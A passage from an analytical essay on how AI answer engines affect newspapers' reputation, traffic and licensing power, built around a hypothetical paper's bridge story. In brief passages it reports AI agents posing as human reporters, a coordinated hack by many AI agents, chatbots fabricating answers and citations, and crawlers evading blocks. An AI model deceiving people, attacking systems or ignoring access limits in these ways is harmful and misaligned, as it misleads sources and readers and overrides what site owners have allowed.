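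The hopeful argument also assumes that worried readers turn to an established publisher. Rasul (2025) notes in *It's All Fake News* that people who grow sceptical of the news media tend to move to alternative channels. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests why. A man who is sure that the roads agency is blameless may read the *Courier*'s report, decide the paper is careless, and trust a podcast host who agrees with him instead. When fakes make him more anxious, he may listen to the host more. The German quiz experiment could not pick up people like him because its participants already read the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

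### Fear of fakes and competition from answer engines

The German experiment tests what people do when they become afraid of fakes, but participants could not choose between the newspaper and an AI answer. Its measure of trust covered only the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcasters, *Bild* and three social media platforms.

The trusted paper in the model gains from having worse rivals, so it matters whether those rivals are social media or answer engines. Fakes flood social media, where anyone can post, and make it a noisier source of news. An answer engine, however, can draw on the *Courier*'s own checked story. Its errors would add some noise, but its noise level might be 2.5, say, compared with 5 for the careless rival. The *Courier*, at 1.9, would then be ahead by 0.6 instead of 3.1, and a reader who would pay to avoid the careless rival might not pay for so small an improvement.

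## Does a newspaper's reputation reach readers through an AI answer?

The *Courier* earned its reputation from stories that readers knew it had published. When the woman asks an answer engine about the bridge at noon, she may get two correct sentences based entirely on the *Courier*'s reporting. The paper's reputation with her improves only if the answer names it and she notices and remembers the name. If she also clicks, the paper may earn some money from her.

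### Names and links

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. Every Overview had at least one link and the median had eight, so a link to the *Courier* would usually be one of several.

Whether the woman sees an Overview depends on how she phrases her search. Overviews appeared for 73 per cent of searches that began with "why", but for less than 10 per cent of searches not phrased as questions. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google also holds Overviews back from searches about the latest news and shows a row of headlines from news sites instead. If she types "Tessel Bridge closed", she will probably see the *Courier*'s headline under the paper's name. She is more likely to get a summary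 if she asks whether anyone knew the bridge was unsafe.

A link in an AI answer may lead to a rewrite or an encyclopedia page rather than to the outlet that found the story. Sulzberger cites a study in which 1 per cent of OpenAI's responses credited the news organisation that had found the information. He did not name the study, and his newspaper is suing OpenAI, so the figure needs confirmation.

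Being well known does not guarantee that a news outlet will be cited in an AI answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluates a government-funded AI service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. The service never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in more than a third of the answers that drew on the open web.

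### Does the name matter to readers?

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people about AI answers for the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent trusted an answer if they completely trusted its source. That fell to about 25 per cent for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10 per cent for one they completely distrusted.

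If people behave this way outside a survey, the *Courier*'s reputation reaches readers through an AI answer. But asking people about sources makes them think about sources. The result is also a correlation, and people who trust most of what they read will tend to trust both the newspaper and the answer. The AOP's members have an interest in the finding too, since they want AI companies to pay for their names.

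People who simply use AI search seem to care less about a source's reputation. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 24,000 conversations from a website where users compare the answers of competing AI systems. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources in an answer significantly affected how satisfied people were with it. This was a fairly weak test, because the systems rarely cited outlets of low credibility and only 9 per cent of their citations were to news sources.

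Neither study shows readers the same answer attributed to different sources, a test that would settle the question. Half of the participants would read about the bridge "according to the *Courier*" and the other half "according to" a site they had never heard of. If both groups believed the answer equally, the *Courier*'s name would not have made it more credible.

A newspaper's name may make only a small difference to how much readers trust an AI answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people became more confident in AI answers when sources appeared beside them. Checking the sources helped people judge which answers to rely on, though some still relied on wrong ones. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle call references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it "ceremonial citations". If any list of links reassures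 readers, an answer engine needs the *Courier*'s name less than the AOP's figures suggest.

### What people click

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4 per cent said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. These are shares of all respondents, including people who never use a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) also gives the shares among users.

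| Where people get news | All respondents who always or often click | Users who always or often click |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

Only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 42 per cent of 9 per cent is about 4 per cent. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), co-author Amy Ross Arguedas explains that the figure is low mostly because few people get news from chatbots. Chatbot users say they click about as often as people who search.

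Surveys are a poor guide to how often people click on links after reading an AI summary. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time when a Google search produced an AI summary, and 15 per cent of the time when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1 per cent of the time. Yet in Tobitt (2025), *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, 44 per cent of American adults said they click on a website often or every time after reading a summary, and 4.4 per cent said they never do.

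Google shows summaries much more often on searches phrased as questions, and people might have clicked less on those anyway, so the gap between 15 and 8 per cent does not by itself prove that summaries stop people clicking. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment that avoids this problem. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33 per cent, but people were no more satisfied with their searches.

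At Pew's rate, 1,000 summaries that linked to the *Courier* would produce about ten clicks on their links. If each summary had eight links and readers clicked them equally often, the *Courier* would get one or two of those clicks. If its name drew three times as many clicks as the average link, it would get about four.

Readers' willingness to click through to the media also varies by service. In Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode. Roughly a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month said they would stop at the answer, as did almost 40 per cent of daily users. Reeves thinks habit makes people complacent, though people who dislike clicking may be more likely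 to become daily users.

Doubt about the answer is one of the main reasons people click through from a chatbot. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent of chatbot users who click do so to verify facts and 43 per cent to check the source. Both shares are higher than for search or social media, by at most nine percentage points. Fewer chatbot users click for more detail, at 51 per cent compared with about 60 per cent of those who click from search or social media.

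A trusted newspaper's name in an AI answer brings in more visits than a distrusted one, but it could also keep some readers from visiting, because they have less to verify. In the AOP survey, 32 per cent of people who completely trusted the sources said they would stop at the answer, nearly the same as the 35 per cent of those who completely distrusted them. Reeves calls this a "Catch 22". However, almost half of those who trusted a source completely or somewhat would click on at least one link, while people hardly ever clicked on sources they completely distrusted.

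### Who gets the credit afterwards?

Most people who read an answer will not click, so the *Courier* can gain from them only if they remember its name. No study seems to have tested whether people can recall the outlets behind an AI answer a day or a week later. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a reader who remembers that the *Courier* broke the story might go straight to its site next time.

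A reader might remember that ChatGPT had the answer, rather than which newspaper reported it. Reputation comes from past work, and the past work she has seen is the engine's. Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, argues in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44 per cent of people who use chatbots for news trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. This could be because good answers built up the chatbot's reputation rather than the newspaper's, or because people who already trusted chatbots were the ones who started using them.

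### How often are the answers wrong?

The most widely quoted test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own stories where possible, and its journalists graded the answers.

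Of the 2,709 answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. Some answers made claims that the cited page did not support, and others gave no sources. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three.

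The graders worked for organisations that want AI companies to change their products. Telling an assistant to use one broadcaster's stories may also have caused false attributions that an ordinary question would not. The assistants were improving, though. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results with those from an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. Advanced Television's article still quoted the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, when it was a year out of date.

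*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found much better results with newer systems. The study tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, made on each of 14 days in February 2026 from that day's stories on six regional services of BBC News. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 per cent correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 answered 85 per cent correctly, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, 69 per cent.

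Multiple choice makes the task easier. On one day's questions, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had to answer without options. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it also wrote the questions. Chatbots that did well on accurate questions got only 19 to 70 per cent right when the question contained a small falsehood. For example, if someone asks why the Tessel Bridge closed after a fire that never happened, a chatbot may explain the fire as if it had.

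More than 70 per cent of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found a correct source, it nearly always extracted the correct answer. A wrong answer about the *Courier*'s story may therefore have little to do with what the *Courier* wrote. Chatbots were least accurate for readers of Hindi, at 79 per cent compared with 89 to 91 per cent elsewhere, and when answering in Hindi they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

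Xu and colleagues tested whether Google's Overviews match the pages they link to. They used an AI model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the linked pages. Two human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sample verdicts. The linked pages did not support 11 per cent of claims. They contradicted or conflicted over 4.1 per cent, and did not mention the other 7 per cent. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers can't confirm it from the linked pages.

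The average Overview made about 13 claims, between one and two of which its links did not support. Google linked to more credible sites in its Overviews than in the ordinary results on the same page, but the quality of the sources made little difference to how faithful the summaries were. An Overview can therefore misstate the *Courier*'s story even though the paper checked it carefully.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how AI services handle false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

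### When the newspaper gets the blame

The EBU's journalists collected many examples of answers that misrepresented broadcasters' work. Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal" to the German news programme *Tagesschau*, but the cited page did not contain it. Gemini presented a satirical segment from Radio France as a factual source. Several assistants linked to pages that had never existed on broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that, on polarising subjects, readers who followed a dead link would think it had quietly removed a story.

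In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible. The question was hypothetical, and few of them are likely to notice such errors in practice. But a reader who can't tell who made the mistake could reasonably blame the newspaper.

The model of reputation from the previous section can be adapted to show this. Suppose again that readers think the *Courier* equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and that an excellent paper never gets such a story wrong while an ordinary one does so 20 per cent of the time. A reader finds out that an AI answer naming the *Courier* was wrong. Let g be how often she thinks answer engines garble a story that the newspaper got right. Then

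Her new estimate that the *Courier* is excellent = g / (0.2 + 1.8g)

| How often she thinks engines garble correct stories (g) | Her new estimate, from 50% |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 45% |

The *Courier* loses standing in every row, even if its story had no errors, and it loses most with readers who think AI answer engines are reliable. In the AOP survey, 37 per cent of people did not realise that AI tools sometimes make up information or sources.

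Better engines would reduce the harm to a newspaper's reputation more slowly than they reduced errors. If they garbled 10 per cent of stories instead of 30 per cent, and readers knew it, the *Courier* would suffer a third as many of these errors but lose two and a half times as much standing from each. Correct answers would win back some of that standing, provided that readers noticed the paper's name on those too. A newspaper can print a correction when the mistake is its own, but it has no way to reach the people who read a wrong answer somewhere else.

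### Trust in answers and trust in newspapers

People trust AI answers about the news less than they trust the news. The Reuters Institute found that 37 per cent of people trust the news in general, 22 per cent trust news on social media and 20 per cent trust news from chatbots. In Britain, only 6 per cent trust chatbots for news. In the five countries where trust in the news fell most that year, trust in individual outlets fell much less.

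In the BBC survey, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. These shares are much higher than the 6 per cent because the questions differ. Summarising a supplied document is easier than finding out what happened this morning, and people may well trust a chatbot to do the first but not the second.

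In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17 per cent of the youngest group get news from chatbots each week, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. Younger people are also more likely to say they would click through to a source. In the AOP survey, a fifth of people aged roughly 25 to 34 said they would definitely need to click on a news link, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 and 8 per cent of those over 55.

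A more serious problem for the *Courier* is that many young people have no opinion of it. Among people aged 18 to 24 who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56 per cent said they had never read one regularly. A newspaper's name in an AI answer can only remind readers of a reputation they already know. Most people over 55 know the established papers, but they rarely ask chatbots for news.

AI answers in search differ because people see them without choosing to. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54 per cent of respondents had seen one in the past week, and half of those who saw them trusted them. Many said they still checked answers elsewhere when the subject was health or politics, where an established newspaper's name should matter more.

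### Could a mention work as an advertisement?

Some publishers see an opportunity in AI answers. Nina Gould, chief innovation officer at *Forbes*, told Digiday in *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* that content which answers a prompt well "gets cited a lot and tends to drive clicks", especially on subjects where the brand has depth, such as investing. On this view, a mention in an AI answer is free advertising, and the few people who click are worth more than the many who used to arrive from Google by chance.

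People who get news from chatbots are attractive customers for newspapers. The Reuters Institute classes 38 per cent of them as "news lovers", its most engaged group, compared with 22 per cent of all respondents. News lovers are also more willing than most to pay for news. Someone who follows a link to the *Courier* to check a fact does so because she thinks the paper will settle the matter, which is a better introduction than tapping a headline by accident.

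Firm public figures on how often these readers subscribe are hard to find, but we can calculate how often they would need to. If AI Overviews cut clicks by 38 per cent, the remaining visitors would have to subscribe about 1.6 times as often as before to bring in the same number of subscribers. That is plausible if the people who stopped clicking were the least interested. The subscriptions lost to chatbots would be much harder to make up. Sulzberger cites a study which found that AI products competing with Google send readers to publishers at a rate 96 per cent lower than Google search does, so each visitor would have to be 25 times as likely to subscribe.

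The comparison with advertising also has a weakness. An advertiser gains some standing from the place where its advertisement appears, but in the AOP's figures the AI answer gains trust from the newspaper. The *Courier*'s name would then work more like an endorsement, which companies usually pay for.

Loyal readers who arrive from AI answers may have been loyal already. If a subscriber asks a chatbot about the bridge and then opens the *Courier* to read the rest, the paper will record her as a committed reader who came from AI. To find out whether AI answers bring in new customers, the paper would have to exclude existing subscribers from the count.

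## Do answer engines need the established newspapers?

Readers see a newspaper's name in an AI answer only if the engine uses that newspaper as a source. The choice of sources also affects what the newspaper can earn, because an AI company has little reason to pay for journalism its engine doesn't need.

### Which outlets the engines cite

Yang also counted 32,865 links to news outlets in the AI answers he studied, which came from twelve OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025. The percentages below are shares of each AI company's news links.

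| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Next | Associated Press, 12.2% | *Forbes* and Al Jazeera, 2.5% each | Yahoo, 2.7% |
| Top 20 outlets together | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |

Two news agencies received more than a third of OpenAI's news links. *The New York Times* was not in OpenAI's top 20, though it came fifth at Perplexity with 1.7 per cent.

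All three companies have released newer models since then, but later data support the same conclusion. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares how five AI systems spread their links among a country's news outlets with how people spread their visits among the same outlets. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Four outlets with 25 per cent each score 2,500, but if one has 70 per cent and the others 10 each, the score is 5,200.

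All five systems' links were more concentrated than the visits. In the median country, the concentration score for links was 1.23 times the score for visits with Grok, xAI's chatbot, 1.35 times with ChatGPT and 2.08 times with Google's Gemini. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few links. The questions also came mostly from American users writing in English.

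Carragher then assumed that every visit from a search engine followed the links in Google's AI Overviews. Ownership of American online news would become 33 per cent more concentrated by his measure, compared with 10 per cent from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. This assumption is extreme, and he has no data yet on whether visits follow links.

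Marketing and data companies also publish rankings, but these are only starting points for research. Digiday reported a count by Buzzstream in which news articles made up 14 per cent of the links in AI answers. Buzzstream's prompts included questions such as whether Sony is better than Bose, so the count is poor evidence about how answer engines respond to questions about news.

### Why these outlets?

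Models from different companies overlap much less in the outlets they cite than models from the same company do. This suggests that reputation alone doesn't decide which outlets the engines cite, since a newspaper has the same reputation whichever engine someone uses. Yang measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (identical citation patterns). Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58.

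Carragher found more agreement. When he ranked each country's outlets by citations, the correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, while the outlets' popularity alone would produce about 0.26. The two results can both be right, because the engines seem to favor roughly the same outlets but differ in which ones they link to most. Popularity doesn't determine which outlet is cited most either, since the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

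Licences may explain part of the disagreement. By early 2025 OpenAI had announced partnerships with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *The Atlantic* and Prisa, which owns the Spanish dailies *El País* and *AS*. It had also listed Reuters among the publishers it worked with on ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI's models cited these eight outlets most, which together received 59 per cent of the models' news links. *The New York Times*, which had been suing OpenAI since December 2023, was not among them. But OpenAI may have sought deals with the outlets it already expected to use most, so the overlap does not prove that the deals caused the citations.

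The BBC is a better test because its reputation is the same everywhere, while answer engines differ in how they treat it. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content and does not appear in ChatGPT's news answers, although it is Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement, does appear. Yet Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that Perplexity cites the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Whether an engine cites the BBC therefore depends heavily on whether its company respects the block.

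News outlets that block AI crawlers are often the more accurate ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 55.4 per cent of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. Blocking could concentrate answer engines' citations on a few outlets simply because fewer good ones are left to cite.

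*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) uses estimates of the visits that AI services sent to 8,082 news and media sites to test whether blocking explains why the visits from Perplexity became more concentrated. By December 2025, 2,331 of the sites had at some point blocked Perplexity's search or retrieval crawlers. If blocking were the main cause, the visits Perplexity sent should have become more concentrated at about the same rate as the sites still open to it. Those sites became only slightly more concentrated, but the HHI of the visits, a measure of concentration, rose from about 260 to about 590. Most of the increase must therefore come from how Perplexity ranks sites or from what its users click.

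Zhou and colleagues also found that, among the largest fifth of sites, visits from Perplexity roughly doubled for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of similar-sized sites that had blocked it. The smallest sites saw no gain. This suggests that when one big newspaper withdraws, another big outlet takes its place. However, the estimate comes from comparing five size groups while Perplexity was growing, so anything else that favoured large sites in those years would look like an effect of blocking.

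None of these studies isolates the effect of search ranking, which may matter most for Google. The best-supported finding is that access and licences determine which well-known outlets an engine uses. Being well known makes an outlet more likely to be used, but does not make it indispensable.

### Answering without the newspaper's page

Citation counts don't show how much worse the answers would be without a particular newspaper. Suzgun and colleagues came closer to measuring this by asking chatbots about that day's BBC stories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 per cent of its answers, yet both got at least 85 per cent of the questions right using facts they had found elsewhere.

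The models did need other sources. Without web search, their accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 per cent, on questions where guessing would score 20 per cent. They did worst on village-level incidents, local administration and remarks by people whom few other outlets had quoted.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four chatbots about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets, some free and some behind a paywall. The answers covered some of the article's own findings 64 per cent of the time for paywalled stories and 70 per cent for free ones. Usually the chatbots found a wire copy, a repost or another outlet's report. A paywall protected a story only when no other source had similar material. A few times the chatbots linked straight to a paywalled page and reproduced long passages, so the paywall had not stopped their retrieval tools.

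"Covered" is a generous measure. Most of these answers gave only part of what the reporters had found, and a language model graded them. About half of the answers also differed from the original article on some point, though a chatbot that drew on a second good source would differ too.

### Who could fill the gap?

Suppose the *Courier* had never existed. An engine could still answer many of the questions people ask about the Tessel Bridge.

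| Question | Who else could supply the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the bridge closed? | The roads agency, or drivers who post pictures of the barriers |
| Why did it close? | The agency's statement, or a news agency that telephones the inspectors |
| What did earlier inspections find? | The inspection reports, if the agency publishes them |
| Did anyone warn the agency two years ago? | The inspector, or a journalist she trusts with her document |

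News agencies are the strongest substitute for a large newspaper. Reuters and the Associated Press have reporters in many countries, cover wars and do some investigative reporting. They are weak on local news because they concentrate on stories that many customers will want. They also sell to newspapers, so they lose income when newspapers close, unless AI companies replace it.

Public broadcasters cover wars and national politics, investigate, and let everyone read them free. The BBC receives 40 per cent of the visits to British news sites in Carragher's data. But public broadcasters can block crawlers, as the BBC does, and they depend on governments for money or legal protection. State-controlled outlets are much worse substitutes for newspapers, partly because people with documents that embarrass the government are unlikely to take them there. Yet when people in 16 countries asked AI systems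 questions in their own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Most of that difference came from Russia and China.

Free sites that rewrite exclusives can supply almost any story within minutes, including an investigation, but only after someone else has reported it. They weaken the *Courier*'s control over its own story without adding to what the public knows.

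Official records and research receive many of the visits that AI services send out. In Zhou and colleagues' data, newspapers received 23.6 per cent of the visits from ordinary search but only 6 to 13 per cent of those from AI services. Organisations and foundations received 11 per cent from search and 22 to 34 per cent from AI services. The difference may only reflect people asking chatbots fewer questions about the news. Official records are good sources on laws, budgets, court rulings and election results, but they leave out anything officials decide not to write down or release.

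Eyewitness posts are often the quickest source for a fire, a flood or an air raid. In Yang's data, 10 per cent of links went to social media, slightly more than to news outlets. A post can show that a bridge is shut but rarely why, and AI-made fakes have made it harder for an engine to identify reliable posts.

Unlike the other substitutes, independent writers can win a source's trust, which is how Marisa Kabas obtained the White House memo on frozen grants. They are good on subjects they know well and can publish a single document quickly, but few could pay for six weeks of checking, a lawyer or a year of reporting from a war zone.

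So the substitutes are weakest for stories that need a confidential source and a long, costly investigation. Such stories were already rare in the French data from 2013.

### Could AI companies gather the news themselves?

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, already do some reporting. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, says that a database of AI projects in journalism lists about 30 outlets that agents largely run.

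One of them, RuntimeWire, reported three hours before *Wired* that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, spotted the disclosure in a live transcript of a talk at a security conference and gave the transcript to his own agents. They checked the disclosure against the speakers' names, official materials and records of earlier incidents. Merket decided that it was news, and RuntimeWire published its first version about six minutes after he gave them the transcript.

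The scoop was real, but OpenAI had already disclosed the facts in the talk. Forward Future, a newsletter enthusiastic about AI reporting, argues that much technology and business news begins this way, with a public post or presentation. That is a fair point, and it applies beyond technology. According to OpenAI, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* uses a tool that summarises transcripts of public meetings across dozens of municipalities and school districts and ranks what might be newsworthy. A similar tool could find a bridge inspection report in council papers that no reporter had time to read, and an AI company could build one without a newspaper's help.

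Some subjects are too risky for this approach. Redazione Zero, an Italian site where no person reviews stories before they appear, bans crime and court reporting and gives no medical advice. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, told Kahn that he put the strictest rules where his own responsibility was greatest. Mistakes on these subjects can ruin someone's life or bring a lawsuit, and newspapers spend heavily on checking such stories.

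AI agents can also send questions to people. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* describes agents that posed as human reporters for Acutus, a website that publishes views that suit the technology industry. Its alleged links to OpenAI remain unproven. Such deception may get a comment from a press office, but it is unlikely to get a document from a frightened employee, who needs to know who will protect her.

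An AI company could pay human reporters instead, and OpenAI has begun to do so indirectly. Under a three-year deal, it covers the start-up costs of 13 local newsletters from Axios, an American news company, and may train its models on Axios's free stories, according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). OpenAI needs local reporting, at least in principle. *A Different Path on Local News*, the newsletter issue that announced the expansion, has an introduction by Adam Cohen, OpenAI's head of economic policy. The issue says that ChatGPT receives about a million prompts a week for local news and can help "provided local journalists are still out there covering it".

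Each Axios Local newsroom has one to four journalists. Robert Sanchez writes two Axios Local newsletters by himself, for a pair of Colorado counties that together are larger than Rhode Island, while rival outlets have several reporters in the same area. He uses ChatGPT to draft records requests, and it identified three requested files that an agency had left out. One reporter with good tools can cover more than he used to. But at most one of the first four cities Axios chose, Huntsville, Alabama, lacked local news, and Axios Local as a whole is not yet profitable.

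The largest AI companies could easily afford to go much further, since five hundred reporters at $200,000 each would cost $100 million a year. But rivals' engines would soon pick up the facts those reporters found, as other sites do with the *Courier*'s stories, and the companies have other uses for the money. The reporters would also struggle to win the trust of anyone with a complaint about an AI company.

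### Needing journalism without needing one newspaper

An engine can depend on journalism and still have little use for any particular newspaper. Suppose ten newspapers cover a country and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting any given fact, independently of the others. An engine that reads all ten misses a fact only if every one of them does, so

Share of facts it can find = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each newspaper's chance of reporting the fact and n is the number of newspapers.

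| | Facts the engine can find |
|---|---|
| All ten newspapers | 97.2% |
| One newspaper drops out | 96.0% |
| Five drop out | 83.2% |
| All ten stay, but each finds half as much | 80.3% |

The engine loses 1.2 points if one newspaper leaves. Ten such losses add up to 12 points, but the ten newspapers together supply 97. If an AI company paid each newspaper only for the points it would lose without that newspaper, it would pay for about an eighth of what they provide. This is how substitutes drive down the price of a licence.

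Real newspapers are not independent, because many of them repeat the same original report. If the *Courier* blocks an engine, the engine can still read other newspapers' rewrites of its bridge story, but if the *Courier* closes or stops sending reporters to look at bridges, those newspapers will have no original to rewrite. The calculation also doesn't apply to the inspector's document, which only the *Courier* has. For that fact n is 1, and the engine needs the *Courier* or a copy of its story.

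The last row of the table shows the shared danger. If one newspaper halved its reporting, the engine would lose 0.6 points, which nobody would notice. If ten did, it would lose 17 points, rather than the 6 expected from adding up the separate losses. No publisher considers the whole loss when it cuts reporting, and no AI company does when it decides whether to pay. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition of American news organisations, sees the same problem in deals like the one with Axios. He told CJR that such a partnership "benefits you but no one else".

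AI companies might not feel the loss of reporting quickly, because an engine can produce an answer even when nobody has done the reporting. Bridgman and Owen turned off web search and asked the chatbots about Canadian events that had happened after their training ended. A small version of ChatGPT gave a substantial answer 72 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of those answers were wrong. For example, it attributed a water crisis in Calgary to flash floods, when the cause was a burst main. Claude mostly replied that it didn't know, and the larger version of ChatGPT made up far less, so better models invent less but still cannot supply the missing facts.

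Cuts would probably fall hardest on local news, where chatbots already do worst. Carragher expects falling revenue to strengthen economies of scale and so further concentrate the industry. The same number of pages would then rely on the work of fewer independent reporters.

If the *Courier* had cut the two reporters who checked the inspector's document, the woman who asked at noon would still get a fluent and accurate reply saying that inspectors had found cracked cables. But she would not learn that the agency had known for two years, and she would have no way to notice the omission.

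## Can publishers withhold their journalism or charge for it?

An AI company can find the *Courier*'s reporting useful and still pay nothing for it. The price depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. A newspaper's outside option is good if it can block crawlers, if readers still come when it does, and if a court would punish an AI company that copied its stories anyway.

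### A price for the bridge story

Suppose that giving an answer engine access would cost the *Courier* 10 units of money in lost readers and be worth 30 to the engine. The *Courier* won't accept less than 10 and the engine won't pay more than 30, but any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the total gain of 20 evenly, the engine pays 20, which covers the *Courier*'s loss and leaves each side 10 better off.

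If the engine could find most of the same facts elsewhere, access to the *Courier* might be worth only 12 to it. The two sides would then have a gain of 2 to share, and splitting it evenly would give a price of 11. If access were worth less than 10, no price would suit both sides.

The bargaining changes if the engine can copy without permission. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of losing in court and paying 25, and each side would spend 1 on lawyers. Copying then costs the engine 6 on average, so it will pay no more than that for a licence. The *Courier* will also accept less than before, because it loses the readers whether or not it signs. Suing would bring it 5 on average, minus 1 for lawyers, so it is better off accepting any offer above 4.

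| | Least the *Courier* accepts | Most the engine pays | Even-split price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Courier* can refuse access | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| It can refuse, but the engine has good substitutes | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| The engine can copy anyway, and the *Courier* can sue | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| The engine can copy anyway, and the *Courier* cannot afford to sue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 5, the *Courier* recovers only half of what it loses. Real bargains are also rarely split evenly, because a publisher that needs cash this year will usually settle for less than one that can wait.

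### Keeping crawlers out

A well-behaved crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before it copies anything. The file states the site's rules for crawlers but can't block a crawler that ignores them.

A hard block is stronger, because the website's server refuses to send the page. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that its crawlers use, so they are easy to recognise. In April 2024, the Times put a hard block on ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks a question, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a crawler that gives a false name and uses an unlisted address looks to the server much like an ordinary reader.

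Sulzberger cites a study, which he did not name, in which about 30 per cent of AI bots' scrapes broke explicit restrictions, including some scrapes of paywalled pages. Because the figure is a share of scrapes, a few crawlers could account for most of the violations.

Robots.txt also matters in court. OpenAI argues that search engines have copied web pages for decades unless a site opted out, so a publisher that knew about its browsing crawler and did not block it in effect gave permission. It says the Times waited nearly a year to block the crawler. OpenAI's lawyers describe robots.txt as a simple way to opt out, yet the company no longer promises in its instructions that ChatGPT-User will obey the file. A publisher that wants to stop that crawler now has to refuse its requests directly.

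### What blocking costs

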